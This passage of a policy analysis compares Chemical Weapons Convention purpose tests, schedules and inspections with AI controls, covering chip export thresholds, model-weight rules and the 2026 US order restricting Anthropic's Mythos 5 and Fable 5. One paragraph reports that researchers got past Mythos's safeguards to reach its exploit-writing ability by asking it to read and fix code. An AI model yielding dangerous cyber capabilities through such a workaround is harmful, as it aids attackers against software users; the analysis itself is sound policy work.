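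The longest-running dispute concerns the CWC's exception for law enforcement. Article II defines a riot control agent, such as tear gas, as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects that soon disappear. Article I forbids using these agents as a method of warfare, but police may use them. The text doesn't make clear whether police may also use stronger chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and opioids. Some governments read the exception as covering more than tear gas because the treaty permits law enforcement "including" riot control.

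The question became urgent in October 2002, when Russian forces pumped an incapacitating aerosol into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most from the effects of the chemical. On the broad reading, this was law enforcement. Critics answered that a chemical cannot be of a type consistent with that purpose if it kills so many of the people the forces are trying to rescue. In December 2021, CWC members decided, with Russia voting against, that using such chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement.

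That decision took 19 years and did not produce a consensus. National laws also word the exception differently. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* limits it to law enforcement "within the State", words the treaty does not contain. An AI agreement with exceptions for "security" or "policing" could lead to similar arguments, probably sooner, since governments already use AI for both.

### A draft clause for AI

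The following clause, invented for illustration, adapts the chemical rule to AI:

1. No party shall train, acquire, keep or transfer a prohibited AI system.
2. An AI system is prohibited if it can give substantial help in causing mass harm, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and scale fit that purpose.
3. Permitted purposes are commerce, science, medicine and other peaceful work; protection against mass harm; and military work that does not depend on causing mass harm.
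4. Mass harm means killing at least 1,000 people, or cutting off power, water or medical care to at least 100,000 civilians.
5. On request, a party must explain how a system's type and scale fit its declared purpose.

In the invented data centre, the protein model and the commercial chatbot might both give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, so point 2 could cover them. They would still be allowed because their purposes are commercial, much as chlorine is allowed for water treatment. The targeting model would probably fall outside the clause, because it does not help to kill a thousand people or shut down a city. A government that wanted to ban it would have to widen the definition of mass harm in point 4.

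The cyber-attack model is the hard case. It breaks into computers, so it could help shut down a power grid. The company says the model is for testing the defences of paying clients, which is a protective purpose. The model is then lawful only if its type and scale fit that claim.

Suppose the company is telling the truth in January, and in June its government orders it to attack a neighbour's grid. The model becomes a prohibited system that day, although its weights haven't changed. Someone who turns chlorine into a weapon must at least fill cylinders and move them, while the model's operator would only have to type in a new target.

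### What could stand in for quantity

Training compute is the easiest measure to obtain but a poor guide to purpose. In the invented data centre, training the chatbot takes a hundred times as much compute as the fine-tuning that produces the cyber-attack model, so the commercial product looks more suspicious. Inspectors also cannot identify excess compute, because lawful demand has no obvious ceiling. A town needs only enough chlorine to clean its water, but a chatbot developer can nearly always say that a larger training run will make a better product.

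Although the number of copies seems closer to a stockpile, it is hard to verify because copying a model takes little time and almost no money. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can move 400 gigabytes of weights in just over five minutes. An inspector who counted one file in the morning could not say how many existed by the afternoon, and one hidden copy would be enough to make more.

Running copies are harder to multiply because they need chips. If each copy of the cyber-attack model occupied eight chips, the data centre's 20,000 chips could run 2,500 at once, and a company with 50 clients would struggle to explain that many. The number of running copies is the best substitute for quantity, but it has two weaknesses. First, the company can justify all 20,000 chips by its chatbot business and load the cyber-attack model onto them when it wants to. Second, an attacker may need only a few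 copies. The CWC's drafters could assume that a militarily useful stock of poison would be fairly large, but a single copy of a model might find a flaw that lets an attacker shut down a power grid.

Training data corresponds more to type than to quantity. A model trained on descriptions of software flaws is plainly meant for some kind of security work, but defenders learn from the same flaws as attackers. Similarly, a chemist needs data on poisons to avoid making them. The drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons was, according to the OPCW group, a commercial tool that researchers had re-parameterised. Counting chips would not reveal such a change, and inspectors who examined only the original training data might miss it.

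The remaining criterion is how specialised a model is. A model that did nothing except plan attacks on water-treatment plants would be difficult to explain as civilian work, as would a factory that made a chemical with no use except in weapons. Inspectors could test for this if they had access to the model. But a developer can get around such a test by using a general model. Large chatbots have many innocent uses, so one with its safeguards removed would pass, even though it might be better at planning such attacks than a small specialised system.

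The CWC has a rule for dangerous by-products that seems relevant to general models. A factory that unavoidably makes a weapons chemical during lawful work does not count as a weapons facility if the chemical is no more than 3% of its total product and the factory is open to declaration and inspection. Dangerous abilities in a chatbot are often by-products too, because a model that learns general chemistry learns some chemistry that poisoners could use. But nobody can say what percentage of a model is dangerous. A developer could measure how well the model performs on dangerous tasks, but that measures capability, and the purpose test was meant to spare drafters from banning capabilities.

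So the default ban and the list of purposes carry over to AI quite easily, but the measurable part of the rule mostly does not. A clause like the one above would depend far more on declared intentions than the CWC does, unless inspectors could see inside the data centre.

### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already defines some prohibitions partly by purpose. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another applies the same test to systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025.

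The word "effect" means regulators do not have to prove what a company intended. If a shopping assistant manipulates people into ruinous debt, it does not matter whether its designers meant it to. The CWC instead relies on quantity to make up for the weakness of intent as a test. An effect test works best for harms that build up across many users, where a regulator can collect complaints and step in. A system that helped to release a pathogen might have no observable effect until it was too late, and its developer could dispute any forecast of what was "reasonably likely".

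The Act's rule on emotion recognition is closer to the chemical treaty because it sets a default ban with permitted purposes, though it has no test of type and quantity. The rule prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who claims a safety reason must persuade the regulator that the claim is true, and the regulator can examine the workplace and the employer's documents.

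The EU AI Act mostly excludes military AI. The exclusion applies to systems insofar as a ministry or private company places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If someone later uses a military system for civilian or policing work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, while military use of the same model remains exempt.

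A developer subject to both the Act and the draft clause would have reason to describe the same cyber-attack model as purely military to avoid the Act, and as commercial and protective to satisfy the treaty. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring governments to share the declarations that companies make under domestic law, though each government would still have to trust that the other had shared them in full.

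### The OPCW's experts on AI

In March 2026, the OPCW published a report by 15 authors from 14 countries who had spent 2025 studying AI and the CWC. Its chapters on misuse do not mention the general purpose criterion or discuss whether it covers AI tools, though the report would be a natural place for an official view on that question. According to those chapters, the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI but could contribute to certification standards meant to prevent misuse in chemistry.

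The treaty's criterion applies to toxic chemicals and their precursors, and an AI model is neither. Article II also covers equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with employing chemical munitions. Software that steered a drone to spread nerve agent might qualify. A model that designs molecules almost certainly would not, because it is used long before anyone employs a weapon. A government that used such a model to develop a nerve agent for its army would still break the treaty, since Article I forbids developing chemical weapons by any means.

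The group nevertheless relies on purpose when it describes how to recognise misuse. The possible warning signs it lists include queries about highly toxic structures "without legitimate purpose" and rapid work on new precursors that lacks a clear commercial or research justification. It also suggests that suppliers of chemical-design software could check users' identities and, where appropriate, their stated reasons for using the software.

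Elsewhere the group recommends that the OPCW consider doing much the same work itself to find gaps in the schedules. AI tools would map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, which may include thousands of similarly lethal variants outside current controls, and look for routes to such agents from unscheduled ingredients. An observer who saw only the queries could easily mistake the OPCW for a weapons programme. The OPCW's work differs in its protective purpose, and in this case everyone can check who is making the queries.

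Cloud laboratories, which the group also describes, could weaken the quantity test in chemistry. These are automated facilities where customers order experiments over the internet, and one survey found 15 organisations that run them. Customers who combine such a service with AI design tools may in principle design and make complex molecules without buying ingredients or touching equipment. Monitoring purchases would then reveal only part of the activity. The chemicals still exist at the laboratory, though, and its digital logs may record more about an experiment than a chemist's notebook would.

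### Can anyone enforce a ban on purpose?

Defenders of purpose-based definitions can point to Salisbury and Douma, where the CWC applied even though the poisons used were not on its schedules. Because there are thousands of possible variants, lists will always lag behind the design of new poisons, and AI is likely to widen the gap. Heydenrych suggests that AI could also help shift the treaty's implementation from lists towards assessing risk, which would bring inspections closer to what the purpose criterion already covers on paper.

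Those two cases are weaker evidence about enforcement, because the criterion made clear how to classify the attacks but did not prevent them, and investigators reached their findings after people had died. Heydenrych stresses that the OPCW is not an enforcement agency. It investigates suspected use when member states ask, it needs verifiable proof, and a three-quarters majority can block an investigation.

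Sceptics also doubt that rules built around chemicals suit AI. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that the CWC rests on the assumption that controlling toxic substances, factories and precursors is enough, whereas AI moves the risk into algorithms, data and models. This description of the treaty leaves out the general purpose criterion, but the objection to inspections is sound because inspectors cannot weigh an algorithm as they can a precursor.

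James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, considers two kinds of agreement on AI and biological weapons. The first is a ban by purpose, in which leaders would make a general commitment not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons. He thinks this is unlikely because the American, Chinese and Russian presidents would have to agree. The second would set performance thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for range and payload, but he thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last. For now he would amend existing treaties, since in his view AI "is not a weapon". But the Biological Weapons Convention is itself a ban by purpose and has no inspectors, so his approach would avoid a new treaty but leave the problem of enforcement unsolved.

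Vague purposes could also erode a ban from within. Ghionis (2025), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, told CWC members that some uses of AI may blur the line between permitted and prohibited activities, and called the gradual acceptance of such practices "creeping legitimisation". The law-enforcement dispute makes this risk plausible. A government seldom announces that it is breaking a purpose-based rule, because it can usually find a permitted purpose that sounds close enough.

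Rules based on purpose are easier to enforce within a country than between rival countries. India's chemical weapons law, published on the legal site Indian Kanoon, copies the treaty's definition, including the test of types and quantities. Under such a law, a prosecutor can seize computers, question staff and read messages, and courts routinely infer intention from such evidence. International inspectors rarely have comparable powers, and a rival government would be reluctant to grant them for its leading AI companies. Between rivals, a ban based on purpose would therefore probably be useful mainly after a defector, a leak or an attack had revealed what a model was for.

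## Control lists for chips, models and weights

A control list restricts the possession, production or export of items, which it names or defines by their technical properties. The drafters decide which properties go with dangerous work, so an official only has to check whether an item has them and doesn't have to find out what its owner intends. This makes a list easier to enforce than a ban that depends on the owner's purpose, but the list is only as good as the link between the properties and the danger. That link is strong for nerve agents, weaker for chips and weaker still for AI models.

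### The three chemical schedules

The CWC has three schedules of specific chemicals alongside its general purpose criterion. The treaty's Annex on Chemicals sorts the chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful industry needs them.

| Schedule | What puts a chemical on it | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past use as a weapon, or a high risk of such use; little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard agent, ricin | A country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
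| 2 | A significant risk, as a poison or an ingredient of one; no large-scale commercial production | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard agent and some inks | Plants declare production above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Past use as a weapon, or importance as an ingredient, but possible large-scale commercial production | Phosgene, which plastics makers use | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

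Negotiators considered each chemical's peaceful uses when they assigned it to a schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspector who finds sarin can therefore identify it with a laboratory test and weigh it without considering those uses again. Many entries also cover a whole family of molecules, so adding a carbon atom to sarin's side chain does not take it off the list. Novichok agents fell outside the original schedules because they have a different structure.

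Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may propose a change to its schedules of controlled chemicals. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation, which takes effect if no member objects within 90 days. Otherwise the conference of members decides. In November 2019 the conference adopted two proposals on Novichok agents and related poisons, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one from Russia. They were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997, and they applied from June 2020. The procedure was slow, but Russia accepted the result even though Britain had blamed it for the Salisbury attack.

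### Measuring a chip

The United States writes its lists of AI chips alone and can change them much faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, gives each listed item a classification number. Classification 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and servers that contain them. The listed properties don't mention the military, although the aim, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its military.

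The main property is total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak multiply-accumulate rate, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model. The formula doubles the rate because each multiply-accumulate contains two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number.

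NVIDIA's H200 can do about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts for half as much, so the score is the same. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the score by quoting a different number format.

Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out two tests for the stricter part of 3A090, which covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200 meets both tests. Its TPP is more than three times 4,800, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.

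The density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips. A company might design a chip with a TPP of 1,600, a third of the main threshold, and plan to sell three times as many. If the chip measures 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.4 and the list still covers it. To get under the 5.92 density threshold, the company would have to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs more.

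### Designing chips to pass

BIS added the density test because its earlier list had been easy to get round. The October 2022 version covered chips with both high performance and fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) recounts that BIS dropped connection speed from the definition in October 2023, which brought both chips under control. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

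A second tier of 3A090 starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just short of the first threshold on TPP and the second on density. But it reads data from its memory faster than the original H100, which makes it good at inference, because generating text often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so the list understated what the H20 could do. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, then let sales resume that summer.

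Even without such designs, a fixed threshold goes out of date. Regulators chose 4,800 to cover the A100, a leading data-centre chip released in 2020, which scores 4,992. NVIDIA's newer B300 scores 54,000, according to National Law Review. Some consumer products now also exceed the threshold. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300, so NVIDIA had to make a slower version for Chinese players.

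The government can also change how it treats listed chips without changing the performance threshold. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved applications to sell H200-class chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. According to JD Supra, a laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must have procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. A listed chip therefore needs a licence, but its total processing performance (TPP) doesn't determine whether the government will grant one.

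### Renting chips instead of buying them

A control list of physical goods applies when someone ships the goods. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could still rent time on chips in other countries, and National Law Review links this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of American AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but a customer can also send data to chips abroad and get a trained model back without smuggling anything.

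BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that advice with the rule BIS issued in November 2026, which took effect on 19 November according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send listed chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as based in one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

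Dividing 12 million by the H200's 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 chips exceed the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s would do the same. The invented data centre with 20,000 chips, if they were H200s, would have about 26 times the threshold. It could still lawfully rent 757 of them to a Chinese company without setting off this rule. At the working speed assumed earlier for each chip, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that company could train the same four models in these times:

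| Model | Training compute | Time on 757 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.5 years |
| Protein model | 10²⁴ FLOP | 38 days |
| Cyber-attack model, by fine-tuning existing weights | 10²⁴ FLOP | 38 days |
| Targeting model | 10²² FLOP | 9 hours |

The threshold would make the chatbot impractical and hardly slow the targeting model. That is roughly what the drafters would want if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training the largest models on rented American chips. But like any limit on size, the threshold fails as a way to recognise military work.

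BIS tried to close some obvious ways round the threshold. It adds together "linked data centers", sites that share work as one system, even if they are connected only through digital networks. WilmerHale explains that if a data centre changes customers after receiving the chips, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, for which the operator needs permission. But National Law Review points out that a chip installed inside the United States has not been exported, so the text of the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents it.

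The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear power over remote access, but Congress had not passed it. BIS still maintains that its 2023 controls already covered exports where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster call such assertions contestable. A supplier that relied on the older advice may now have to decide whether to report itself.

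### The exclusion for recommender systems

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products a shopping site shows or which video comes next. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for sorting or recommending what a business offers its users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the suggestions must draw on users' behaviour, their past transactions or the attributes of the items. A system designed or used to generate new content doesn't qualify.

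This exclusion makes the list depend partly on use again. A supplier that relies on it must be able to show that the restricted customer's computing goes only to such a system, and must file an online report with BIS. TPP can't help show this, because a thousand H200s have the same TPP whether they rank shoes or train a chatbot, and they could do one during the day and the other at night. The exclusion would no longer apply if the shopping site's recommender began to write short product descriptions, even on the same chips.

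The supplier can't see the work done in the data centre, so it depends on the data centre's account of its customers, and the data centre may depend on the customer's account of its software. Measuring power use would probably not show whether the work is civilian, because training recommender systems also uses power. Deciding whether software is "commercial" requires judgement, since software that ranks videos by how likely a user is to watch them could rank drone images by how likely they are to contain a tank.

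The drafters limited the problem by making the licence requirement the default. A company that wants the exclusion has to claim it on record, and a false claim gives investigators something definite to prosecute, which a vague statement of peaceful intentions would not.

### Listing model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended control lists to model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule created classification 4E091 for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to export such weights, with exceptions for some companies and allied countries.

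Training the commercial chatbot in the invented data centre took exactly the threshold amount of compute, and the targeting model took one ten-thousandth as much. Like TPP, the threshold selected for size, on the assumption that the models most useful to an enemy would take the most calculation to train. This is reasonable for general abilities at any given moment, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. DeepSeek's V3 took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, judging by its reported size and training data, yet it matched leading American chatbots on many tests when it came out in December 2024.

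DeepSeek had also published V3's weights, which would have excluded them from 4E091 at any size. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that this exclusion left most open-source AI development outside the controls. The drafters had a practical reason for it, since a licence can't restrict a file that anyone may already have downloaded. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish. Adding a published model to a control list would not remove the existing copies. The CWC's members, by contrast, could add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 after Salisbury and then inspect for them, because the poisons still had to be made and stored somewhere.

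4E091 was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the older rule also let exporters send each customer 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H200s. The new threshold of 12 million is less than half that figure, though it covers computing provided to restricted companies rather than yearly shipments. Neither number marks a natural boundary between safe and dangerous amounts of computing.

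### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department controlled two AI models by name. Its letter to Anthropic, an American developer, required a licence before any foreign national could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mythos 5 was strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, which Anthropic had recently released, was built on Mythos 5 and had safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

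The letter's restriction applied to foreigners, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers. Its other models stayed available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that researchers had found a way round Mythos's safeguards, which gave access to its ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if it was right about GPT-5.5, the letter restricted a named model and left the same ability available elsewhere, whereas a TPP threshold, despite its faults, applies to every chip manufacturer.

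On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The government withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls. The government therefore lifted them in return for promises about the company's conduct, and never published a technical limit that the models had to meet.

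Mayer Brown suggests a more regular approach, in which BIS could identify the technical features that worried it and put them in a temporary category of the control list, so that all developers would know where the limit was. BIS would then have to specify those features, and a measure of cyber-attack ability would be problematic because defenders need much the same skills.

### Catch-all controls

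The June letter was a form of catch-all control, which restricts an unlisted item when the supplier knows, or the government tells it, that the item may go to a prohibited end use or end user. Governments adopted such rules for weapons of mass destruction after Iraq bought ordinary commercial goods for its weapons programmes in the 1980s. The rules cover gaps in the lists that list-makers can't foresee, and governments can apply them without setting a new threshold.

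Suppose a customer orders 500 graphics chips that are too slow to appear on any control list and asks the distributor to deliver them to a missile institute in an embargoed country. A catch-all rule forbids the sale even though the chips are unlisted. But if the customer orders through a company that makes restaurant software, the distributor may not know about the institute, and the rule won't stop the sale unless the government finds out and warns the distributor.

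Purpose therefore matters again, but the test is what the supplier knew about it. This is easier to investigate than the buyer's intentions, since a prosecutor can read the supplier's emails and order forms. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable. The November 2026 rule makes ignorance harder to claim by requiring the chip supplier to collect the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, the supplier is presumed to have known of a prohibited use until it resolves the doubt. The rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular customers or destinations.

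Catch-all controls can also cover products designed to fall outside a list. After October 2023, sellers had to notify BIS before exporting certain chips below the thresholds, in what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "gray zone". The government could then object to a chip that stayed under the thresholds but defeated their purpose. The letter to NVIDIA about the H20 had the same aim.

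Catch-all controls make it harder to predict what the rules will cover. The letter to Anthropic relied partly on a catch-all for military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using those grounds so widely, and a customer with staff in Canada sued. A rival government would have even less reason to trust a rule whose scope one side could change so quickly. An agreement between states could include catch-alls, but it would need a body accepted by both sides to decide when those catch-alls applied.

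### Where lists still work

A good deal of history supports the critics. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), compares the June order with American attempts in the 1990s to restrict exports of encryption software, and argues that such efforts have generally failed. Software is easy to copy and many people can write it. Advanced chips are different because few companies can make them and each one has to be manufactured.

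The controls have changed what buyers do. Companies have accepted slower chips and rented computing abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if they could get all the chips they wanted. This shows that the lists raised costs, but it doesn't show that they stopped any particular military project.

The November 2026 rule also tightens control at chip factories. A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, must presume that certain advanced chips are listed data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption and now requires a licence for many such chips if it hasn't approved or authorised the designer. The foundry has to know who designed the chip and be able to document certain features, but it doesn't have to guess what the chip is for. There are few enough advanced foundries for officials to check them.

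Access to a model can also be a chokepoint, as long as the developer keeps the weights private. A single letter shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide on the day it arrived, because every customer reached them through systems that Anthropic controlled. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models if they apply at the right points. Chips are one obvious point, since a state that downloads a large model still needs hardware to run it for many users. Chip controls would do little against someone who needs only a few copies.

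A chokepoint's effectiveness also depends on who controls it. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes how, in May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips probably broke American export rules. The warning could deter a bank in Europe, but Washington has no easy way to enforce it inside China. Export lists restrict what crosses a border, so they become less effective as a rival learns to make its own chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules also cover domestic production, because each member declares what its factories produce and admits inspectors to check. For a chip list to do the same in an AI agreement, China and the United States would both have to declare the chips they make and use at home.

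## Whether AI is more like chemistry or biology to verify

Declarations of chips or models would be worth little unless the other side could check them. Two precedents are chemistry and biology, dual-use fields whose weapons treaties ban items by purpose in similar words. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has inspectors, partly for political reasons, but much of the difference is physical. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material that leaves residues, while a biological weapon can start from a vial. Large AI training runs have a physical footprint more like that of chemical or nuclear plants, while fine-tuning and stored weights are closer to biology.

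### What chemical inspectors do

Every CWC member has a national authority, which collects information from companies and passes it to the OPCW. Britain's is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers its declarations, inspections and licences. Factories must declare scheduled chemicals that they handle above set amounts. They must also make a declaration if, in the previous year, they made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Nerve agents and mustard agent contain those elements, so a factory that already handles such chemicals could more easily switch to making weapons.

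The OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, and 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* welcomes a budget that restores the figure to 241 in 2027. That number may still change, since members were due to discuss changes to the 2027 programme in late November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Governments have declared roughly 5,000 factories that are open to inspection, so 200 visits reach about 4% of them a year. If the OPCW chose at random, a given factory would have about a one-in-three chance of a visit over ten years, but in practice it visits riskier factories more often.

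An ordinary chemical factory gets five days' notice of a visit that lasts about a day. Inspectors compare its equipment and records with the declaration. They can also take samples, which they usually analyse on site against the OPCW's reference library of relevant chemicals. They can set the instruments to show only matches with that library, so they learn whether a nerve agent or its ingredients are present without learning the recipe for the company's new pesticide.

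That test does much to protect trade secrets, and legal rules provide the remaining protection. In a statement to the *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the OPCW's deputy head described a strict regime under which members disclose enough information to demonstrate compliance and the OPCW protects that information. American chemical manufacturers had helped negotiators work out the inspection rules in the 1980s, which made it easier for the US government to accept them.

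OPCW members must declare riot control agents such as tear gas but need not accept regular inspections of their stocks. The OPCW therefore cannot verify that only police forces use these agents, as its head acknowledged in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). An AI agreement that exempted police or security models from inspection would have the same gap.

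### The inspection nobody has requested

The CWC's routine visits check declared sites. To look for hidden ones, any member can request a challenge inspection of any other member. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that these inspections can start at 12 hours' notice and that the accused country cannot refuse them. The OPCW keeps its staff trained for them, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). But no member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

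A request amounts to a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The OPCW can't start this kind of inspection by itself. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), its head said he had no authority to act on his own initiative on allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, and had received no sufficiently substantiated request.

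The timetable would work badly for AI. After the 12 hours' notice, the accused country has up to 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival at its border to let them onto the site, or five days in all. The country may also cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still swab a pipe after that, but logging off the computers at a data centre would hide nearly everything they had come to see.

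Syria shows how much chemical evidence can survive. The Assad government joined the CWC in 2013, hid parts of its programme from the start, and fell in December 2024. A sample from an undeclared site that inspectors visited in August 2025 still contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. Samples the OPCW took at another site that November showed indicators of nerve agents.

The same case also shows how slowly inspectors correct a false declaration. The OPCW has reported 26 problems in Syria's declarations since 2014 and had resolved 7 of them by March 2026. More than 100 sites may still need a visit. Inspectors had also arranged to examine 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, but when they arrived in January 2026, Syrian officials said the cylinders were gone. The next day, the officials said that someone had removed them a month earlier and that a local scrapyard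 had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found metal parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, but a deleted AI model leaves no such remains to examine.

### How biology lost its inspectors

In 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) asked government experts whether verification was technically feasible. The group, known as VEREX, examined 21 measures. Some work from a distance, such as satellite surveillance and tracking of scientific publications. Others require people on site, such as interviews, sampling and medical examinations of staff. Each has a weakness when used alone. A satellite can photograph a building full of fermenters but not what is growing in them, and a sample may contain a dangerous organism that the laboratory keeps to make a vaccine. VEREX reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could be useful.

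Members then negotiated a binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. The chair of the negotiations, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 210 pages in spring 2001. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations. The host government would have largely controlled what visitors saw during the random visits.

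The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. It argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger biodefence secrets and confidential business information. It also feared the protocol would weaken its export controls. Wasil and colleagues single out the worry about proprietary information. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year without agreement.

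The first two objections conflict, because tougher visits would catch more cheats but expose more secrets. Supporters of the protocol replied that imperfect visits would still make cheating riskier. In chemistry, the matching test eases this conflict because finding a nerve agent in a pesticide factory is by itself strong evidence of a violation. Biologists can identify anthrax just as reliably, but finding it in a vaccine laboratory doesn't prove a violation.

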